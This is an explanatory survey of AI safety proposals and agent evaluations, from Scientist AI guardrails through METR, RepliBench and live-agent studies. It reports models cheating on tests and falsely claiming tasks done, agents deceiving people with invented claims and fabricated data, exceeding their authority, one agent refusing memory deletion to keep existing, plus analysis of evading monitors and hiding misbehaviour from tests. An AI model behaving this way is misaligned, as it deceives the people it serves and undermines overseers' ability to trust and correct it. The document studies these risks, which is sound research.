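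An ordinary language model that has read many engineers' reports learns to write what engineers write. A Scientist AI would process the reports differently. If a dam's operator wants to raise the water level and an engineer it employs writes "the dam is safe", the system would first turn that sentence into a record of who made the claim, who employed them and in what year. It would then have to explain why the engineer made the claim, and one possible explanation would be that it is true. The designers call this contextualisation, and they hope it will let a model learn from human writing without taking on human aims.

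A second stage trains the predictor. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, such as "the dam will fail within ten years", the predictor returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior *P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability that follows from some starting assumptions and a fixed body of *n* pieces of evidence. Another component, the explainer, can generate intermediate statements, such as "the foundations have shifted", for the predictor to assess and average over.

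What happens after someone uses a prediction does not affect the system's training. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance, and the safety argument depends largely on it. If training rewarded the system whenever a dam held, the system might learn to exaggerate the danger so that operators would lower the water. Rewarding it only for explaining fixed evidence does not create that incentive.

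In the final stage, the predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm if the system gives its answer and if it withholds it, and a guardrail blocks the answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too much. The same guardrail could check the actions a separate agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes to open the dam's gates, which would raise the chance of a flood downstream from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The odds would rise about tenfold, so the agent would be stopped if the guardrail's threshold were lower than that.

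### What the 2026 proof covers

The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The intuition is that one wrong answer rarely causes a catastrophe. If a disaster required the predictor to understate a danger in 20 answers, each with an independent 10% chance of understatement, all 20 would occur together once in 10<sup>20</sup> cases. Rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers could favour this rare pattern, but training that ignores consequences provides no such incentive. The actual proof is more careful than this multiplication and limits the probability that training will end in one of the dangerous predictors, which the paper argues are a tiny fraction of possible predictors.

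The intuition can fail if the independence in that example does not hold. If none of the evidence mentions a crack in the dam, even an honest predictor will understate the danger every time. The paper states that its proof measures safety against what the evidence supports, not against the truth. The proof also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

Scientist AI remains a research programme. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and contextualisation has to work on a vast amount of human text. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the proof, describes it as a formal case resting on assumptions that the paper proposes experiments to test. Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according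 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany.

### If others build agents anyway

Building a safe predictor doesn't stop others from building agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, citing an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars and arguing that competition favours more autonomous systems. They replied that governments may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits of AI without agents, and that if companies build agents regardless, a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for those agents.

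The second answer still requires research on agents. To test whether a guardrail catches dangerous plans, its designers need agents that produce such plans. They also need to know whether an agent can word a plan so that the predictor underestimates the harm. Existing agents would be enough to start with. LawZero's alternative therefore reduces the need to study existing agents much less than the need to build more autonomous ones.

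People can also turn a predictor into an agent. The 2025 paper describes a loop that asks the predictor what one should do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and asks again. A short program could run this loop. If someone asked which plan would keep the dam at full output for a century, an honest predictor might rank highest a plan that stops anyone from switching the turbines off. The loop would then carry out that plan, even though the predictor was not trying to make it succeed. Safety would depend on the guardrail working and on nobody removing it.

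The agency would at least be in a program that people wrote and could inspect, rather than hidden in a trained model. This is an advantage over current agents, but it would not protect against someone who wants an unguarded agent. LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of its system.

A critic in a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that the distinction between reinforcement learning and Scientist AI breaks down at high levels of ability. A participant replied that the danger is a matter of degree, and that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over a longer time, has the system interact more closely with the world, and leaves more of the world between the model's actions and the result. As an extreme case, the participant described a system trained for years on a company's share price while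 taking many actions a second.

Developers could therefore make agents safer without giving them up. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and is rewarded only for what happens during the current session. Opening the door ends the session, so the agent gains nothing from affecting the world outside. He admits that it would be inconvenient for much economic work, so companies are unlikely to choose it unless they have to.

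### Keeping people involved

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less radical change, in which developers concentrate on systems that ask people for guidance and leave high-stakes decisions to them. It expresses the trade-off as *U* = *V* × *S* − *C*<sub>h</sub> − *C*<sub>e</sub>, where *V* is the value of a completed task, *S* the success rate, *C*<sub>h</sub> the cost of human work and *C*<sub>e</sub> the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is the amount that maximizes *U*.

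In an example with invented figures, an agent completes customs forms worth $100 each. Working alone, it succeeds 90% of the time and its errors cost an average of $15 a form, so *U* is $75. A human checker costs $12 a form, but raises success to 97% and cuts the cost of errors to $3. This raises *U* to $82, so the company pays for the checker. Now suppose a better model succeeds 97% of the time alone, with errors costing $4, so *U* is $93. Adding a checker might raise success to 98% and cut the cost of errors to $2, but *U* would fall to $84 after the checker is paid, so the company dismisses the checker.

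Zou and colleagues expect this, predicting that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. Their argument is therefore about which systems to use first, not a permanent reason to avoid autonomy. It is also weaker for existential risk than it looks, because a company calculating *U* will count the errors it has to pay for, but not human extinction, which would leave no company to pay. If society included extinction in the calculation, even a tiny chance of it could justify keeping the checker. But nobody can estimate that chance, or even *S* and *C*<sub>e</sub> for an agent without a checker, unless someone has tested agents working alone.

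### The comparison with gain-of-function research

The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* takes an example of gain-of-function research in biology from Wikipedia. Influenza B infects people and harbour seals. A scientist who altered it to infect rabbits could learn which genes determine its hosts, and perhaps how to block those genes. The fear is that the altered virus might escape.

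Building a more autonomous agent to see how it behaves resembles gain-of-function research on viruses. In both cases, researchers create a new hazard in order to prepare for it, and an accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Both also lead researchers to misjudge the balance of benefits and harms. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that scientists tend to see the benefits of their own work as closer and more real than its harms. He was talking about virologists and about academics who want dangerous AI models to be openly available. He preferred contained study to release, a milder position than the one he takes on long-term planning agents.

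The post's own example shows why some researchers think they can't avoid such work. Suppose a model would need a particular set of abilities to overpower humanity, and someone builds a detector for that set. To test the detector, they would have to give some system at least part of the set. They could reduce the risk by putting one dangerous ability into a small model that lacks the others, but a detector that works on that model may fail on a large model that has them all.

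The comparison is less useful for deciding what to restrict. Biologists can name the functions they worry about, such as host range and ease of transmission. In AI, most of the abilities that make an agent dangerous, including programming, planning and persistence, also make it useful. One commenter on the post remarked that "all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter", so what matters is how dangerous the new function is. Another gave an easier case to judge, saying that DeepMind probably shouldn't train its general-purpose model Gato to find unknown security flaws.

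Three other differences matter for the choice between building and measuring:

- A virus doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. An experiment on a capable agent may carry a similar risk of accident and reveal less, because the agent can behave differently when it recognises a test.
- Companies don't sell enhanced viruses, but they do sell increasingly autonomous agents. Refusing to do the research prevents less of the hazard in AI than in biology, unless the companies also stop.
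- A virus in a freezer stays as dangerous as it was. A stored model can become more dangerous when someone writes better software to run it, which is the capability overhang again, so a judgement that it was safe to keep may expire.

Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which regulators have applied to gain-of-function research, because the harm from advanced agents could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. They take the principle to mean that people should evaluate such risks carefully before taking them. This is a strong argument against building an agent more autonomous than any that exists, but it also supports examining the agents that companies have already built, since leaving those unexamined is also a risk of unknown size.

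## Controlled tests of what agents can do alone

Most critics of building more autonomous agents would still let researchers test existing agents. The value of the results depends on how well the tests work. ARC Evals ran some of the first controlled tests on language-model agents in 2023.

### ARC Evals' tests of 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) examined how close language-model agents were to replicating autonomously, and whether they could acquire resources and adapt to new challenges. ARC Evals built four simple agents by combining language models such as GPT-4 with scaffolding that let them run commands and use a web browser. It gave the agents 12 tasks, from looking something up on Wikipedia to carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person.

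ARC Evals had experimenters supervise every run and approve each action in the browser, though they sometimes let several routine steps go ahead before checking. They had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to contact someone who hadn't consented, or to do anything illegal or unethical. In the phishing task, the experimenter played the victim. GPT-4's messages to a TaskRabbit worker came from a separate experiment with different rules.

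The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. But the study warned that its tests could not rule out autonomous replication by near-future agents, and that further training of existing models might produce much more competent agents.

ARC Evals also concluded that the agents had proved far too weak to get around their supervisors. This conclusion was reasonable in 2023, and the team acknowledged that it might change as models improved.

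### Auto-GPT and the decision to redact

ARC Evals' tests, which were meant to warn people about autonomous agents, helped inspire Auto-GPT, one of the best-known early examples. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote Auto-GPT, told the team in a written exchange that OpenAI's description of the tests in the GPT-4 system card had inspired him. ARC Evals disclosed this in an account of the risks of its own work and conceded that the danger of advancing such agents was "not merely hypothetical".

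ARC Evals replied that a project like Auto-GPT would probably have appeared soon anyway, because the developers of LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had started independently and before ARC Evals published anything. Although ARC Evals was judging its own conduct, this is decent evidence that others were already working on similar ideas. It is weaker evidence about when someone would have released a program that pursued a goal by itself and attracted so much attention.

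ARC Evals then removed material from its 2023 report, including complete transcripts of its agents' runs and detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. It did this as a precaution, because some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns. The team's own best guess was that a fuller report would have lowered the risk on balance, and it was sympathetic to Christiano's case for publishing, though less confident of it than he was. It said it might publish the material later, and invited safety researchers to ask for access in the meantime.

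The Auto-GPT case shows that even a short description of a test can lead someone to build a more autonomous agent. It doesn't show how much sooner agents arrived as a result, because that depends on when a similar program would have appeared without the system card. If another hobbyist would have written one a month later, popular agents arrived at most a month sooner because of the description. The description may have had no effect on AI companies, which had their own reasons to build agents.

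One case also cannot show how often this happens. ARC Evals could confirm the connection because Richards was open about it, but an engineer at an AI company who took an idea from a published test would have little reason to tell anyone. The lack of other confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

The redactions would not have prevented this case, because Richards was responding to the idea of the tests rather than their technical details. They may not have prevented much else either. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how an outsider wrote a new agent and reproduced results from the study. Without the transcripts, a competent programmer could apparently get about as far as ARC Evals had, though the transcripts might have helped someone get further.

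### How an autonomy evaluation works

By 2024 ARC Evals had become METR, and its method had become more systematic. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o that year, it went through these steps:

1. **Choose the tasks.** METR used 77 tasks in 30 families, covering programming, cybersecurity, machine learning, research and reasoning. The shortest took people about a minute. One of the longest, removing near-duplicates from a collection of texts, took them 23 hours.
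2. **Give the model tools.** The agent could run commands and Python code, and it worked until it submitted an answer or used up its budget.
3. **Find out how people do.** Contractors, most of them with technical degrees and work experience, attempted most of the tasks in the same environments. Their times served as a measure of difficulty.
4. **Score the runs.** The agent tried each task ten times, and each attempt earned between 0 and 1. METR averaged the results, giving equal weight to each band of difficulty so that easy tasks could not dominate.
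5. **Draw out the model's full ability.** Evaluators call this elicitation. They look at why the agent failed and ask whether better prompts, tools or training would have helped.

GPT-4o did about as well as people who had 30 minutes for each task. The human results are an unreliable baseline because at most two people attempted each task, their times varied widely, and they often weren't specialists in the subject. If a contractor took eight hours on a task that a specialist could do in two, an agent that completes it will seem more capable than it is.

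Elicitation matters even more when the question is whether an agent is safe because it is incapable. METR's reviewers identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. They judged that 68 (45%) reflected a real limit on the model's ability, 78 (51%) looked fairly easy to fix with general improvements, and 6 would have needed changes tailored to the task. In one run, an agent that had to find the word behind a scrambled code attempted one search and then submitted "fence", apparently at random.

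METR also tried fixing one kind of mistake by hand. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion, went back to that point in each run, and made the model choose again. Four of the ten then succeeded. METR had picked a mistake it expected to be easy to fix, so the result doesn't mean that 40% of all failures would disappear, but it does show that a small change may be enough for an agent to complete a task it had failed.

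Scaffolding can make a comparable difference. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, compared agents on a standard set of software problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolding from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal set-up. The gap has since narrowed, for reasons the institute could not determine.

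To show that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to try hard to make it succeed, and may end up building a more capable agent. The evaluator can at least keep the improvements private, as ARC Evals tried to do, but a developer who wants a better product will look for many of the same ones.

### RepliBench

A test of whether an agent could copy itself across the internet would be dangerous if it were fully realistic. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) avoids this by dividing replication into parts and testing each one in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The institute worked backwards from a successful replication to the abilities it would require, and grouped them under four headings. Its 20 evaluations each contain several tasks. (The institute's summary gives the total as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

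| What the agent would need to do | An example from the tests | How the best models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud computing company | Well with company websites and cryptocurrency, but they failed every identity check |
| Obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Copy a model's weights from a protected server | They failed against the more realistic defences |
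| Install itself on new computers | Set up a copy that can set up further copies | They struggled |
| Stay running | Build a system for managing a network of machines | They struggled to set up anything robust |

The institute tested seven leading models, and none could do everything on the list. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. These figures use pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would score 52% if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>). Pass@10 is a sensible measure for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it exaggerates the danger from an agent whose first failed attempt would alert someone.

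RepliBench provides better evidence that an agent can't replicate than that it can. An agent with all the skills tested may still fail to combine them, and the institute doesn't claim otherwise. Lacking one skill rules out replication only if the agent can't skip the step that requires it. The institute notes, for example, that identity checks would be a significant barrier for an agent without human accomplices.

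The models also didn't always try. Some claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, some left out parts that seemed ethically dubious, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. A low score may therefore reflect reluctance rather than inability. Reluctance is a less dependable protection because a different prompt or further training could remove it.

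The institute's later trends report uses 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, but by the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. These models were still best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

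### How long a task agents can complete

METR's time horizon reduces a model's results to one number. If *t* is the time that a task takes a skilled person and *h* is the model's time horizon, a simple curve for the model's chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, for illustration, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes half of all 40-hour tasks, but it reaches 90% only on tasks of about 4.4 hours or less. So a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave the agent alone for a week. It also doesn't mean that the agent works for 40 hours, since agents are often much faster than people.

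Horizons have grown faster than even METR's staff expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Citing *The Information*, Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

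The direction of the trend is much clearer than the exact numbers. For Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour estimate, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests were running out of tasks that were hard for the latest models, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January when it described an enlarged set that those models could already mostly do. With *b* at 1 in the formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 92% of one-hour tasks and a model with a 24-hour horizon completes 96%, so short tasks can barely distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires long tasks, but METR had few of these, and for many it had estimated how long people would take instead of measuring it.

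Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret, as METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. By mid-2026 METR's set contained over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. On one of them, METR caught the model extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The AI Security Institute also found cheating when it tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them sometimes broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

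*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a November update to METR's tests, an attempt to keep up with capabilities that the full title calls "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some whose results a computer can't check automatically. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

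These results limit what we can infer from a time horizon about work outside the test. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. Most of METR's earlier tasks also had checkable answers, but ordinary work often doesn't. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

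Uuk and colleagues had this kind of gap in mind when they rated studies on external validity. The gap is mildly reassuring about loss of control, because an agent trying to escape human control would have to make many decisions that no test suite could score. But weak judgement also makes agents more likely to cause accidents, and developers are working hard to fix it.

### Models that recognise a test

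A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. It may also hide an ability or look for a trick in the scoring.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

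They summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

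Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another, so using a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. The source of the real conversations also mattered, because every model rated records written by Claude as more like real use than records written by other systems. A careless mix of sources could therefore change which model seemed most aware. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects but could not guarantee that the models answered honestly.

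EvalDetectBench measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether an agent considers the possibility unprompted or acts on its suspicion. Li and colleagues cite other evidence on those points. In one set of experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the possibility that it was being tested in up to a third of its runs. When researchers altered the internal signals that go with evaluation awareness in some models, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. The AI Security Institute, however, searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found no model reasoning about doing so, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. A model might also do badly on purpose without writing down its reasoning.

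Suppose a dangerous agent distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, its suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in both settings, and it misbehaves only when its suspicion of being tested is low enough. By a rough calculation, it would have to hold back in nearly half of its real work to avoid misbehaving in more than 5% of tests. At an AUROC of 0.76, it would have to hold back in about three-quarters. Present levels of awareness therefore already make a clean result much less reassuring, because the agent could pass 95% of tests and still be free to misbehave in about half of its real work at the higher AUROC, or a quarter at the lower one. Avoiding detection does require the agent to give up opportunities to misbehave, but it gives up fewer as it gets better at recognizing tests.

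### METR's report on agents inside AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 relies less on any single test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used those models. METR mainly examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

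METR first assessed what agents could do, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of what agents did for them. Where progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. For instance, they could recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

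METR judged whether agents would attempt something harmful mostly from incidents that companies had reported, publicly or privately, and from cheating in its own tasks. It gave little weight to scenarios staged to provoke misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The motive it found was therefore closer to reward hacking than to the self-preservation of Omohundro's chess robot. An agent could still start a rogue deployment just to finish a difficult task.

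METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This conclusion is more useful than a time horizon for deciding on safeguards, because it considers what the company would do as well as what the agent can do. But it is a judgement drawn from many kinds of evidence, and outsiders can't check the confidential part. The reassuring half of the conclusion depends on companies investigating actively and on agents' weaknesses in stealth and judgement, which may not last. The report covers February and March 2026, before the release of models such as GPT-6 Astra.

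One part of the work avoided the problem of evaluation awareness by having a person play the AI. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Because the most advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. The experiment exposed a weakness in a real safeguard without requiring anyone to build a more dangerous agent, but the inference about current models holds only while models need to write down their plans and monitors can read them.

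## Agents left to run in live settings under observation

Most controlled tests end when the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget. Some researchers have instead left agents running for days or months among real people and watched what happened. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this kind of study an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The agents work on a few long, messy tasks, and researchers judge the results mainly by reading the agents' records closely.

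An agent in such a study can fail because it lacks a skill, trusts the wrong person, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. The last of these is closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom feared. Better models may fix a lack of skill, but misplaced trust becomes more dangerous as an agent improves, because whoever deceives the agent can use its abilities.

### Agents of Chaos

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, a long-term memory and a computer's command line. Four used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could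 run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, they filled an invented owner's mailbox with emails containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. The agent refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number. When he asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, so a test using only the direct request would have missed the leak.

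In another case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually reset its email software with her approval, which cut off its own access to the account. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still on the provider's website. Ash lacked skill, but it also wrongly trusted the approval of someone who was not its owner and had no authority to approve the reset.

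The researchers also exploited a real mistake by Ash, which had published a post naming six of them without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered as inadequate, until it had removed names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. Ash refused to delete its entire memory file, saying it would no longer exist "as a coherent agent".

That refusal looks like the self-preservation Omohundro predicted, but another test suggests that it depended more on who was asking than on any settled aim of staying intact. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in a channel where they had already talked, because the account's permanent ID had not changed. In a new private channel, it accepted him as the owner and deleted all its memory files when he told it to.

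Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a few failed attacks would have been weak evidence that the agents were safe. The agents withstood some attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake system commands. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that vulnerabilities existed, not to estimate how often attacks would work.

They think better engineering could fix some of the failures, such as missing tools. Misplaced trust may be harder to fix, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. A separate program could check who sent a message, but the model might still follow instructions hidden in a document its owner asked it to read.

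The isolated machines and invented personal data limited the possible harm but did not eliminate it. After the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner got Ash to email a fabricated accusation to its contacts. The agents were also less autonomous than their access suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, and even when told to work independently, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may have been partly responsible.

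### Project Vend

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop and played the part of its wholesaler.

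Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, reports that the shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

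On March 31, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not say exactly what caused the confusion.

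Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described the second phase that December. The company had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and changed how the business worked.

| Change in phase two | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them | Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both were more realistic |
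| Better records of customers and of what each item had cost | The tools helped Claudius avoid selling stock at a loss |
| An AI "chief executive" to supervise Claudius | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for T-shirts and other custom goods | Many of its products made a profit |

Claudius's loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Claudius and its AI supervisor were both ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the rate was well below California's minimum wage.

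The supervisor agent is the part most relevant to loss of control, because some plans for overseeing advanced AI rely on other AI systems. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" without being asked to, until firmer instructions stopped this. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A closed test of either agent alone would not have revealed this.

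The staff were also better at finding weaknesses than a simulated market would have been, because they enjoyed trying to get things for free. When they began to lose interest, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Most of these failures involved misplaced trust or poor judgement. Anthropic suspected that the models' training to be helpful made them too eager to please. The possible harm was small, partly because Claudius had to ask a person before buying anything.

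### From a fridge to employees

Andon Labs has since given agents much larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm, managed by one called Mona. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America, in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the aim was to see how models behave in situations that will become common.

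Mona arranged the café's electricity, outdoor seating permit and supplier accounts. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made only $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of the text the model could process at one time. In November, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

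These agents can affect people's livelihoods. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written. Dismissing someone with that record may be reasonable, but forgetting the policy could just as easily have led to an unfair decision. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for workers.

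The research value of these businesses is open to question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to promote Andon Labs. An interest in publicity may affect which stories a company tells, even if those stories are true. Andon Labs also does more than measure existing agents, since it has to build systems that let a model hire staff and run a business.

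### The AI Village

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run a longer experiment, the AI Village, which anyone can watch online. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and email, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models pursued 16 goals there between April and December 2025. They worked on weekdays, at first for two hours a day and later for four.

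With help from people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and held an event in a San Francisco park for 23 people. After the organisers closed the chat to outsiders, one agent's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week. The agents also recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, but according to AI Digest's timeline, they never set up the conditions they had planned to compare.

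While promoting a tool for people in poverty and an online game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to strangers. Most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. The organisers discovered the emails during the project and later told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. In the experiment with human participants, the organisers had to stop the agents from misleading people about payment and ethics approval. A sealed test with simulated recipients could have revealed the false claims, but not that some real people considered the agents' later thank-you emails spam.

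Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning to find out whether such falsehoods were deliberate. In 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. Many false statements came with no such admission, so this count doesn't measure how often the agents deceived people. OpenAI's o3, for example, often filled gaps with invented data and later treated the data as real. It once convinced the other agents that they had a list of 93 contacts, and they wasted more than eight hours on it.

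Many of the Village's failures were due to incompetence or to agents trusting each other too readily. Others were closer to agents pursuing unwanted goals. GPT-5 and o3 kept abandoning their assignments, sometimes for weeks, to work on spreadsheets nobody wanted. The false claims about charities were more like reward hacking, because they served the goal the agents had been given.

By late 2025, agents in the Village more often assumed that they were in training or a test, even though their emails were going to real people. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, referred to the date "in this simulation". Tests of evaluation awareness can easily overlook this mistake, and an agent that makes it may be careless with people it takes to be simulated.

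In 2026 the organisers repeated the charity goal with newer models, and the agents raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience. People could no longer join the chat, and the novelty had worn off. The agents produced better work, including several websites and a promotional video, but aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents.

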